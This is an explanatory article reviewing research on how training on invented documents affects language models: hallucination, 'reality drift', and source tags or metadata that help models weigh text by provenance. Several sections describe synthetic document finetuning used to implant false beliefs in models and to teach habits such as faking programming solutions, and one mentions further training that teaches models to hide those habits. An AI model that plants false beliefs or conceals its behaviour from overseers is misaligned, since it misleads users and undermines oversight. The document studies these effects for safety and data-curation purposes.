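Here sᵢ is the answer attached to example i, and L is the penalty for predicting P when the answer is sᵢ. In ordinary finetuning, the best P gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the attached answers. Suppose an invented dataset has 100 unknown customers, with 70 orders marked "delivered" and 30 marked "delayed". The best blind guess for any unfamiliar customer is then a 70% chance of "delivered".

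Kang and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In one experiment they finetuned it on multiple-choice questions, making the answer to the unfamiliar ones B half the time and C the other half. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

They got a more useful result with trivia questions by changing the answers to the unfamiliar training questions to "I don't know". The model then increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar new questions, while still mostly answering familiar ones correctly. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to random training questions instead, the model's use of that answer no longer depended on how unfamiliar a question was.

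Mock customers are always unfamiliar to a model, because it can't have learned about them in pretraining. If a company finetunes a support chatbot on invented conversations that confidently state order dates and balances, Kang and colleagues' result suggests the chatbot will also state them for real customers whose records it can't see. The company could avoid this by including the invented record in the prompt of each training example, so that the model learns to read the answer from the record instead of guessing. This is an inference, since the experiments used trivia and exam questions, not mock customer data.

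### Realistic invented names do more damage

Finetuning a model on unfamiliar facts can also make it less accurate on real facts it previously got right. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) finetuned small models on a mixture of facts the models could already state correctly and facts they couldn't. They measured accuracy on other facts the models could already state, which were left out of the training set. This accuracy reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the new facts. It stayed high when the training set contained only facts the models could already state.

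They then made up places and taught a model which country each was in. Some had realistic names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model's accuracy on real places was 39 points below its peak after a million realistic names, but at most 4 points below after a million random identifiers.

The researchers replaced one or two tokens in some of the realistic names with random ones. The table gives the results for 10,000 invented places. The similarity column shows how close the model's internal representations of these places were to those of real cities before finetuning.

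| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each new fact changes the score of every possible answer for each place already stored:

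change in score = learning rate × push towards the new answer × overlap between the two places

If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, "Greece" also gains some score as the answer for Milan, because the two places have similar representations. After enough such changes, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". Training on a random identifier raises its answer's score just as strongly, but affects Milan little because their representations barely overlap.

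This is direct evidence that invented records can cause false statements about real things. But training continued until the model had learned every invented place, which wouldn't happen with records that appear once in a web crawl. The result is more relevant to companies that finetune models on mock databases. Customer names like "cust_0417" might do less damage than names like "Dora Hallworth", though they would be less useful for teaching a model to write natural letters.

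Kaplan and colleagues also tested two remedies. One penalises the model when its outputs drift from those of an earlier version of itself. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new facts. The other trains only the attention layers, the parts of the model that combine information from different words. The model then learned the question format but only about 1% of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the known ones. That would suit a developer who wants a model to learn the form of mock data without its content.

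A dataset may be risky even if only part of it is invented. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models hallucinated more when one type of knowledge in the finetuning data was entirely new to them. This had more effect than the overall share of new knowledge in the dataset, and the errors spread to other tasks. A finetuning set that mixed real product information with invented orders would fit this description, since all the information about orders would be new to the model.

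### Invented facts from the model's own reasoning

Some of the invented facts a model learns come from its own output. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and the training process reinforces those that earn a high reward. Developers often reward only the final answer, although the model may first write a long chain of reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after writing in its reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona. The reward then reinforces the false statement along with the correct answer.

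One study trained six open models on questions about stories and general knowledge, collected false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers, and turned those statements into multiple-choice questions. After being rewarded for a false statement, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set.

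The model had taken back many of the false statements within the next few lines, but these corrections did not stop it from learning the errors, at least when the reward covered all the reasoning equally. The increases for retracted and unretracted statements were within 0.18 points of each other in every model. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a false statement in a quiz doesn't mean the model would produce it unprompted in an ordinary answer, but they found that the statements also became more probable as text for the model to write.

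### Learning from documents about fictional events

Specimens are usually documents rather than question-and-answer pairs. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) studied whether models learn facts from realistic documents about events that never happened. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o make up the events, outline the people, places and other details in each, and turn each outline into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They also had it write quiz questions, and kept those it couldn't answer without seeing the documents.

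The researchers continued training several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models then did better on a multiple-choice quiz about the events in the fictional documents, although they had never trained on the questions. Larger models improved more. Models trained on web text alone did not improve in this way.

Some of the improvement didn't come from learning particular facts. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues left a third of the events out of training, the models also improved on questions about those events, though slightly less. The models may have learned what sort of detail GPT-4o tends to invent, or documents about different events may have had too much in common. A model that learns the style of invented details could become better at making up plausible ones, but the quiz didn't test this. It also didn't test whether the models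 took the events to be real, or whether the training caused reality drift.

The models learned least from the outlines, which set out the invented facts as structured lists. This may be partly because the training set had only about 66 outlines, so the models soon memorised them word for word. If models also learn less from specimens with a structured format, they would learn more from a sample letter than from a sample table. C4's filters tend to keep letters and remove tables, so they would leave in the specimens that models learn more from.

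Training on the fictional documents didn't noticeably damage what the models knew about the real world. The models became slightly worse at predicting the answers to real trivia questions, but the same happened when they trained on web text alone. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, found large losses of real-world knowledge, perhaps because they trained their models on short questions and answers until the models had fully learned the invented facts.

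None of these experiments used specimens from real web pages, so they don't show how much hallucination such pages cause. To test this directly, researchers would train two models on the same crawl, replacing the specimens with other text for one of them, and compare the models' answers about little-known people and firms. They would first have to find the specimens, including those whose labels the extractor had removed.

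## How models separate real things from fictional ones, and how training blurs the line

Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, normally gives Harry Potter about a 1% chance of being real. After further training on machine-written documents that have nothing to do with Harry Potter, it gives him a 55% chance. The training taught the model the invented facts in those documents, but also made it worse at telling invented things from real ones.

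### Reading belief from the next word

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, ran that experiment. They give the model a question and the start of an answer, such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", where Tavoxidine is a name they made up. Then they compare the probabilities the model assigns to "real" and "fictional" as the next word:

belief = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

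If "real" gets 6% of the probability and "fictional" gets 2%, the belief score is 75%, because the score ignores the other 92%. "Belief" is only a name for this score. The researchers average it over seven wordings of the question and several sets of developer instructions, and they adjust for length when an option is longer than one token.

Reality separation compares the scores of two groups:

reality separation = average belief in real things − average belief in fictional or made-up things

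Reality drift is how much of the separation between real and fictional things a model loses through training, measured on things the training documents never mentioned. The table shows the calculation for four entities. The scores for Harry Potter and the Tyrell Corporation, the android maker in *Blade Runner*, are from the experiment. The scores for Marie Curie and Mount Everest are invented, but close to the model's average for real things.

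| Entity | Belief before training | Belief after training |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie (invented scores) | 94% | 94% |
| Mount Everest (invented scores) | 92% | 92% |
| Harry Potter | 1% | 55% |
| Tyrell Corporation | 3% | 53% |
| Reality separation | 93 − 2 = 91 points | 93 − 54 = 39 points |

The drift here is 91 − 39, or 52 points.

The starting scores overstate the model's ability, because Nutter and colleagues kept only the wordings and names that the model handled well before training. They tried fifteen wordings and rejected eight. With one rejected wording, "In truth, X is" followed by "real" or "not real", real and made-up things scored almost the same, although a person would take it as much the same question as the others.

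The real things on their list are also easy. The list has 50 of them, including Tokyo, Google and penicillin, along with 49 things from well-known fiction and 47 made-up names such as Orrenhaus Labs. The researchers searched the web to make sure nothing matched the made-up names. People have written a great deal about all 50 real things, so a model could do well just by telling famous names from unfamiliar ones. A small, real furniture shop might score no higher than Orrenhaus Labs. A high reality separation therefore doesn't show that a model could pick the invented Dora Hallworth out of a list of real customers.

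Another weakness of the next-word score is that the model may have been unlikely to write either word. In four of the seven wordings, the two options together typically got less than 5% of Qwen's probability. As a check, the researchers let the models write replies and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether each reply treated the thing as existing. The two methods agreed closely on which models had drifted most. But the next-word score overstated belief in famous fiction, which after training averaged 53% by that score and 30% in the written replies. For made-up names, the two figures were 60% and 58%. The retrained model would probably answer correctly about Harry Potter more often than the 55% suggests, but not about Orrenhaus Labs.

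### Reading belief from inside the model

The second measurement doesn't depend on the model's answer at all. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns the activations at the end of a statement into a probability that the statement is true:

P(true) = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

The a's are the activations, the w's are weights that the researcher fits, b is a constant, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

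To find the weights, researchers collect activations for statements they know to be true or false. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a blog post about small Llama models, uses the simplest method, subtracting the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. In an invented model with only two activations per token, if true statements average (5, 2) and false ones average (1, 2), the weights are 4 and 0. The probe then uses only the first activation, which differs between true and false statements.

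Nutter and colleagues fitted their probes on 1,600 statements about general facts, cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. They then applied the probes to statements such as "Orrenhaus Labs exists in the real world." None of the original 1,600 statements were about whether a company or person exists, so a probe that works on both sets detects something fairly general about truth.

A probe can still mislead, because the pattern it finds may correlate with truth without being what the model uses to answer. Finetuning can also change the activations so that a probe fitted beforehand no longer classifies them correctly. The researchers checked for this and found that the old probes still distinguished true statements from false ones on other subjects, though less accurately than before.

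### How to make a model believe something false

The training that caused the drift is called synthetic document finetuning. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that all assume a chosen claim is true, then train another model on them with ordinary next-token prediction. AI safety researchers use it to study how a model would act if it held a certain belief or had a certain bad habit.

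In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. A language model proposes types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and then specific documents, which it writes and revises. For each claim, the researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

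They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tested how deeply the model held each one. In the first tests, they checked whether the model used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating how much a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. The finetuned model generally did, unless the claim was absurd.

The researchers also put the model under pressure by telling it that somebody had just finetuned it on something false and asking it to reason from first principles. In another test, they had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. The model kept defending most of the claims, and sometimes it tried to persuade Claude. More thinking time made almost no difference to a second model, Qwen3-32B, which seldom changed its answer partway through its reasoning.

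Simply telling a model the false claim in its prompt gave shallower results. The model used the claim in its work but often dropped it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports the same weakness in a hybrid method, which finetunes the model to believe whatever facts a tag in the prompt contains.

Truth probes gave more mixed results. Ordinary probes mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then looked for any direction in the activations that would separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, using a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together. They found one that separated most of the false claims, but it failed for the most plausible ones, which included every claim about events after the model's training data ended.

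This is worrying for specimens because they are highly plausible. If a sample letter says that a Ms Hallworth bought two oak shelves, nothing the model already knows contradicts it. Absurd claims were harder to implant. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law would use the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

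Models may not always hold beliefs as deeply as these tests suggest. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models expressed different attitudes when asked directly related questions, but their behaviour in practical tasks did not change. This may differ from the baking example partly because those documents promoted views on controversial subjects, while a baking program has to include an oven temperature.

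### Labels that the model reads and learns past

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to see what made them convincing. Consistency and direct statement of the claim mattered a lot, while realism mattered much less. Early drafts contained unfilled slots such as "[Name Here]", and removing such signs did little to strengthen the belief. It also didn't matter whether the documents named real experts, invented ones or none at all. A person would take an unfilled slot as a strong provenance signal, but in these experiments it did little to prevent the model from adopting the belief.

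Explicit warnings did hardly any better. The researchers began every document with a sentence saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed exactly which parts were untrue. These warnings weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When the researchers showed the model such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily found the warning and answered no. So the model mostly failed to apply the warnings during training, even though it could understand them when reading a document.

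The researchers did prevent the belief when they turned the documents into conversations, each beginning with an instruction that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. After this training, the model answered normally when the instruction was absent. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Putting the same kind of instruction at the top of a document weakened the model's belief in the claims but didn't reliably prevent it.

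Labels on sample documents may still be useful. In these experiments, a warning had to counteract 40,000 documents that repeated the same claim, while a "Fictional example" label above a sample letter doesn't have to overcome that repetition.

### Drift in things the documents never mentioned

Nutter and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach models four odd habits, such as promoting themselves or faking solutions to programming problems. For each habit, about 40,000 documents attributed it to PRISM-4, an invented AI system from an invented company called Nexus Research. One document is a letter from the company's billing department to a Stanford academic who had disputed a $12,750 invoice. It has an address, a date and an invoice number, and could pass for a sample business letter.

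The models came to treat Nexus Research and PRISM-4 as real, as intended, but they also came to treat things unrelated to the documents as real. Qwen's average belief in unrelated made-up names rose from about 6% to 59%, and in famous fictional things from 8% to 52%. The table gives averages over the four habits, with separation in points.

| Model | Real vs made-up | Real vs fictional | Real vs made-up, by probe | Belief in PRISM-4 and its maker |
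|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 87.4 | 84.8 | 30.0 | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained directly | 31.4 | 38.6 | 9.7 | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, update transferred | 69.7 | 63.0 | 18.6 | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B before training | 78.0 | 86.5 | 28.6 | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trained directly | 22.6 | 50.3 | 11.1 | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, update transferred | 66.1 | 81.2 | 20.7 | 97.8% |

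The gap between real and invented things shrank in both the next-word scores and the probes, but in different ways. In the next-word scores, real things stayed near 90% and invented ones rose. In the probes of Qwen's activations, invented things rose only from 45% to 50%, while real things fell from 76% to 60%. The probe result looks more like a general weakening of the distinction between real and invented things than a new belief that Orrenhaus Labs exists. Either change could lead to false statements, but a model with a weaker distinction might also start doubting things that are true.

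At least some of the drift is reversible. The researchers trained the Qwen models a second time, on conversations meant to teach them to hide their new habits. Separation between real and made-up things had been about 31 points after training on the documents, and it recovered to 44 or 56 points depending on the method used in the second round.

### Training the base model and transferring the update

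The rows marked "update transferred" refer to a technique called grafting. A base model has been through pretraining only, and post-training is what turns it into a chatbot. Most researchers apply synthetic documents to the finished chatbot because it is quick. Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the documents instead, and added the resulting change to the finished chatbot:

grafted model = finished model + (base model after the documents − base model before them)

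This is addition and subtraction, done separately for each parameter. To use invented values, if a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, training on the documents moves it to 0.53, and it is 0.61 in the finished chatbot, then its value in the grafted model is 0.61 + (0.53 − 0.50) = 0.64.

In grafted Qwen, the gap between real and made-up things shrank from 87.4 points to 69.7, and the model treated PRISM-4 as real at least as firmly as the directly trained version did. It gave the Tyrell Corporation an 18% chance of being real and Harry Potter 25%. A model can therefore come to treat one invented company as real while keeping most of its doubt about other invented things.

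Grafting sometimes teaches the habit itself less well than direct training does. On a 100-point scale for how strongly the habits showed, Llama scored 74.6 with direct training and 42.5 with grafting. The gap was much smaller for Qwen, which scored 60.9 with direct training and 53.6 with grafting. Some of grafting's advantage could therefore come from changing the model less.

The researchers suspect that direct training interferes with what the model learned in post-training. They tested this with OLMo-3-32B, whose developers have released copies from each stage of its training. Updates learned at any stage after post-training had begun reduced the final chat model's separation by 23 to 30 points. An update learned just before post-training reduced it by less than 3 points.

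In a slower experiment, they trained Qwen's base model on a mixture of synthetic documents and ordinary web text, then post-trained it themselves on 200,000 examples. This model treated the invented company and its product as real with as much confidence as the others did, but its belief in unrelated made-up things was only 5 points higher than that of a comparison model not trained on the documents. Of all these experiments, this one most closely resembles training on a web crawl that contains invented records.

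The directly trained model in the comparison was trained on the synthetic documents without the web text, so mixing in web text may explain part of the effect that seems to come from the timing. Commercial models also go through far more post-training than the models in this comparison, and nobody knows how that would change the result.

### What a marker at the start of each document does

In another test, the researchers put the same short marker at the start of every synthetic document. They didn't train the model to predict the marker, so it learned what tends to follow the marker without learning to write it. Slocum and colleagues had already used this method to stop models from bringing up implanted claims in unrelated conversations.

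The marker removed much of the drift. In directly trained Qwen, average belief in unrelated made-up things was 27.7% with the marker and 58.8% without it. Belief in famous fiction was 25.7% with the marker and 51.7% without it. Combining grafting with the marker worked best, reducing belief in made-up things to 9.7%, not far above its starting level.

The marker probably works by letting the model learn that unfamiliar companies are real in text that follows the marker, rather than that they are real in general. Since users never type the marker, much of what the model learns this way stays out of its ordinary answers. In the junk-biography experiment, the token was on the useful text and helped models to favour it, whereas here the marker was on the invented text and helped to contain its effect.

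But the marker also weakened the habits the researchers wanted to teach. Directly trained models scored 12.8 points lower on those habits, and grafted models 9.6 points lower. When the researchers ran the marked updates at one and a half times their normal strength, the grafted models again had 30 to 52 points more separation than the directly trained ones, which means that much of the drift in the directly trained models had returned. So the marker may work partly by making the whole change smaller. That would be a drawback for someone who wants to implant a habit, but it would help a curator who doesn't want the model to believe the text.

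### Famous fiction and names nobody has seen

In the table, Llama kept 50 points of separation between real things and famous fiction after direct training, but only 23 between real things and made-up names. Pretraining text repeatedly describes Sherlock Holmes as a fictional character. Orrenhaus Labs never appears there, so a model can only distinguish it from real things by its unfamiliarity, and training seems to weaken that distinction more easily.

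In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference without training the models. They asked 21 open models whether various true statements were correct, then asked again after adding 100 other statements to the start of the prompt for the models to treat as true. Some of these came from fiction, such as one that puts the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used words the researchers had generated, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

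They counted how many true statements the models abandoned:

retraction rate = true statements no longer judged true / true statements judged true at first

If a model accepts 80 true statements at first and only 40 of them the second time, the rate is 50%. For statements about where cities are, the typical rate was 27% after fictional statements and just over 50% after generated ones. For word definitions, it was 34% after fictional statements and either 49% or 67% after generated ones, depending on how the researchers built them. The difference was weaker for statements about medical treatments.

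The models could also answer that a statement was "neither true nor false", which counted as a retraction, so some may have become more cautious without coming to believe anything false. The statements they retracted were often obscure or ambiguous, such as one placing Lima in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio.

Dies and colleagues ran a parallel test on activations. They relabelled the fictional or generated statements as true and fitted a new probe with those labels. The new probe rejected fewer than 8% of the factually true statements in every subject. These models' representations of true statements seem much more stable than their answers to a question that follows a page of nonsense.

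Ordinary specimen documents are full of unfamiliar names, such as Dora Hallworth. Knowledge of famous fiction doesn't help a model with these names, which are among the kind that models have the most trouble with.

### Do ordinary specimens have the same effect?

Most differences between the synthetic documents and the specimens on the web make the specimens less dangerous. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents to be believed, and every document in a set supports the same claim. Slocum and colleagues found that it usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to instill a belief, far more than the few pages that mention any one invented customer.

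Drift is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it doesn't depend on any single name. A crawl may contain a huge number of sample letters, each with a different customer, and together they could teach a model that unfamiliar names in letters belong to real people. For real letters, though, that is a sensible assumption. The slow experiment with Qwen also suggests that a model can train on many invented documents before post-training and still tell real things from fictional ones nearly as well afterward. The models that Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained on fictional events likewise lost little real-world knowledge.

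Narrow training of any kind may cause some of the damage, whether or not the text is false. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* compares training on false and ordinary text, using a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. Before this training, a probe gave true statements an average score 0.88 higher than false ones. After training on synthetic documents supporting one of three false claims, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on conversations about booking trips, or on ordinary helpful conversations, left it at 0.88 or 0.89. But training on maths problems, which aren't fictional, cut it to 0.75, about as much as the false documents did.

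The booking conversations look a lot like mock data for a travel agent, yet they did no harm by this measure. The experiment tested one small model on 40 simple statements such as "The Great Wall of China is in China." It didn't include made-up names, where Nutter and colleagues found the largest effect.

The experiments more closely resemble what a company does when it finetunes a finished chatbot on a large set of invented documents about its own products and customers. The company would be training late, on a narrow subject, with thousands of consistent texts about people and things that don't exist, which is nearly the same training that lowered Qwen from 87.4 points to 31.4. Its chatbot might still answer questions about the products well, and the damage would show only when somebody asked about a company or a medicine that the documents never mentioned.

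## Whether models can learn to weigh text by its source

Slocum and colleagues found that a plain warning at the top of a training document does little to stop a model from believing plausible false claims in it. A mark may have more effect if the rest of the training text gives evidence that documents carrying it are wrong. Researchers have looked for this effect using random strings, web addresses and tags in the prompt as marks.

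### Learning which tag to trust

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) ran the most direct test in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They took 4,000 famous people and six facts about each, such as occupation, nationality and century of birth, and gave the people random aliases. Short "definitions" in the training text link each alias to a person. Each definition starts with a source tag of six random characters, so the model can't know from pretraining what the tag means.

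In the first stage, the researchers finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag were always correct, and those with the other were always wrong. For example, if a correct definition linked an alias to Cleopatra, the answers about that alias were true of Cleopatra. The definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model had to connect them across documents.

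In the second stage, the model saw only definitions, for new aliases and new people. These definitions were all correct, whichever tag they had. Because there were no questions to check them against, the tag was the only hint about which ones to believe. The table shows the design with invented tags and aliases.

| Stage | Definition | Questions in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| First, reliable tag | qwmzrt xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
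| First, unreliable tag | plkvod abc Socrates | What did abc do? Actor |
| Second, reliable tag | qwmzrt bgn Darwin | None |
| Second, unreliable tag | plkvod hje Curie | None |

Afterwards, the model answered more questions correctly about people like Darwin than about people like Curie. Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the differences over 20 runs, with new random tags each time, and call them "small but significant". The gap was wider when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. They call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

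The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so a developer watching only the training loss would have missed the difference. The unreliable tag also didn't completely block learning. In the first stage, the model's answers were slightly worse with wrong definitions than with none, which means it had absorbed some of them.

The effect first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters and grew with size. Part of that growth may come from larger models having learned more about the famous people, since a model can't use the link to Socrates without information about who he was. The effect also appeared in Llama 2, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles (where it was weak), and in an image classifier.

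The researchers also gave some of the new definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the unseen tag than with the reliable one, which is hard to explain. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag. The two-stage result might mean that the model had learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one. That would help with placeholder content, but it would also mean that the model gives a lot of trust by default to sites it knows nothing about.

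Other training text contradicted the wrong definitions, but nothing on the web contradicts the specimen naming the invented Dora Hallworth, because other pages never mention her. The special token in the junk-biography experiment suggests that a model can also learn how much to trust tagged text from whether the people in it come up again. But a shop's real customers rarely come up again either, so ordinary web text gives a model little reason to trust shops over stationery sites. A curator could supply the missing evidence by adding questions about some known specimens, with answers saying that the customers are invented.

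### Two explanations

One explanation concerns the direction in which each training example pushes the model's parameters. If a definition and the questions about it push in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this as

alignment = average of cos(push from a definition, push from one of its questions)

The cosine is 1 when two pushes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In an invented model with two parameters, pushes of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. After the first stage, the pushes from new definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with the pushes from their questions than were those from definitions with the unreliable tag, although the model hadn't yet trained on either kind.

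Ordinary training uses small batches of examples and tends to settle where different examples push the model in similar directions. This may be how the alignment arises. If so, larger batches should weaken the effect. They did, but they also made the model worse at everything else, so the result only modestly supports this explanation.

The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions with the two tags in different places, and learn in the first stage to retrieve mainly from one of them when it answers. The two explanations could both be true, since the first is about why training produces the effect and selective retrieval is about how the model's parameters encode it.

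To test for retrieval, the researchers fitted linear probes to the model's activations while it answered questions about an alias. In the main experiment, the probes couldn't detect which tag the alias's definition had carried. The model therefore probably doesn't retrieve the tag and then use it to judge the definition. If the same is true of specimens, a tag may reduce how much of the Hallworth letter a model internalises, but the model may be unable to identify what it did learn as coming from a sample.

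The model may learn that one tag means "this is true" and the other means "this is false". The researchers ran a related test that skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model did better on the "is" definitions than on the "is not" ones when asked for names, but not when asked about details such as the country where a person lived. So knowing what a label means had only a limited effect on learning, which fits Slocum and colleagues' results with written warnings.

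### Web addresses as source tags

Crawlers record the address of every web page they fetch, so web text already comes with a source tag, but most training pipelines discard it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) added a line to the start of each document naming its site, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model used this line as context but wasn't trained to predict it. They left the addresses out for the last tenth of pretraining because a model trained only on text with addresses did badly when a prompt had none.

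A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on text labeled with web addresses, scored as well after 160 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 240 billion. The researchers then tried replacing the site's name with other labels.

| Label before each document | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Site, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
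| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Site name scrambled into a random string | 56.7 |
| Topic of two or three words, written by a model | 56.6 |

Scrambled names worked as well as readable ones, so a label only has to show which documents belong together, not that they come from, say, Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues suggest that this grouping might help the model learn which groups are useful and prioritise them, or might just help it organise what it learns, without rating any group's quality. Only the first effect would make a model give less weight to a site full of sample letters.

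Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested more kinds of label on a model of similar size. With full web addresses as labels, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Neither a score for educational quality nor a label giving the page's topic and format (24 categories of each) sped up training. Adding either of these to the web address cancelled the benefit.

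Even the benefit of addresses depended on the prompt. When each test question followed five worked examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training. With no examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. A longer prompt probably gives the model more clues about the kind of text it is reading. The researchers also tried Gao and colleagues' training schedule and found no gain, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

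A follow-up study, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), changed the conclusion about quality scores and formats by using more detailed versions of the same kinds of label. The researchers replaced three quality levels with a two-digit score, and had a language model write free-form descriptions of each page's topic and format instead of choosing from a list.

| Label before each document | Average score on nine tests |
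|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality, two-digit score | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, freely worded | 47.3 |
| The same five blank tokens every time | 47.1 |

Only the detailed labels helped. With the two-digit quality score, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion of ordinary training. But five meaningless new tokens, identical for every document, recovered much of the gain (last row), so some of the benefit of detailed labels may have little to do with their content. The model's attention to these tokens differed between good and bad documents, so it may have used them to infer each document's quality on its own.

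The researchers also tried putting the label at the end, so that the model had to predict it from the text. Freely worded topic and format labels worked as well there as at the start. A specimen label might be worth putting at the end too, since the model would have to practise recognising specimens. In the Hallworth letter, though, the only clue would be the example.com address.

### Would a "template" label help?

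A label with only two values, "template" and "not a template", is even coarser than the quality levels and formats that gave no benefit. Judging by these studies, it wouldn't make pretraining any faster. But its purpose is to change what a model internalises, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues did that with just two tags. Coarse format labels may add little because a model can usually recognise a recipe or a forum thread from the text. Nothing in a realistic specimen letter shows that the customer is invented, so even a one-word label adds information there.

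A more detailed label would probably still be better. "Sample order letter, customer and prices invented" separates the invented parts from the layout and phrasing, which a model should learn. A full web address may already provide some of this detail. If the Hallworth letter came from the invented address example.com/sample-letters/order, the address would restore some of the information lost when the extractor deleted the heading and menu. In *Beyond URLs*, the full address helped more than either the site name or the rest of the address alone.

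None of these pretraining studies measured hallucination about invented records. Their tests, like those behind Dolma's filters, covered school science, common sense and similar subjects. The closest is TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests Gao and colleagues used, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Their model scored 38.5 on it with addresses and 35.2 without. But an ordinary model trained on 50% more text scored 37.8, so most of the improvement could reflect faster learning in general rather than better judgement about sources.

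### Tying a belief to a tag

A tag can also limit when a model acts on a false claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a "facts" tag in its prompt, so that safety researchers could test how it behaves under many beliefs without training a new model for each.

The researchers generated about 10,000 false claims and synthetic documents for each. They put a tag containing the claim before each document and trained the model to predict the document but not the tag. They also mixed in documents about true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. When they trained on documents alone, the model also expressed the false beliefs in answers where no tag was present. They reduced this by adding ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag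 or an irrelevant fact, and training the model to answer them as the original model did.

The researchers then put new false claims in the tag. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without naming the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000, a rise of about ten points for each tenfold increase in training claims. These new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, while rates were lower for claims from two public datasets.

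This method preserved the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones better than ordinary synthetic document finetuning did. The scores below run from 0 to 1, so a separation of 0.842 is 84.2 points on the scale used earlier.

| Qwen3-8B | Belief in real things | Belief in invented things | Reality separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained with claims in a tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
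| Ordinary synthetic document finetuning | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

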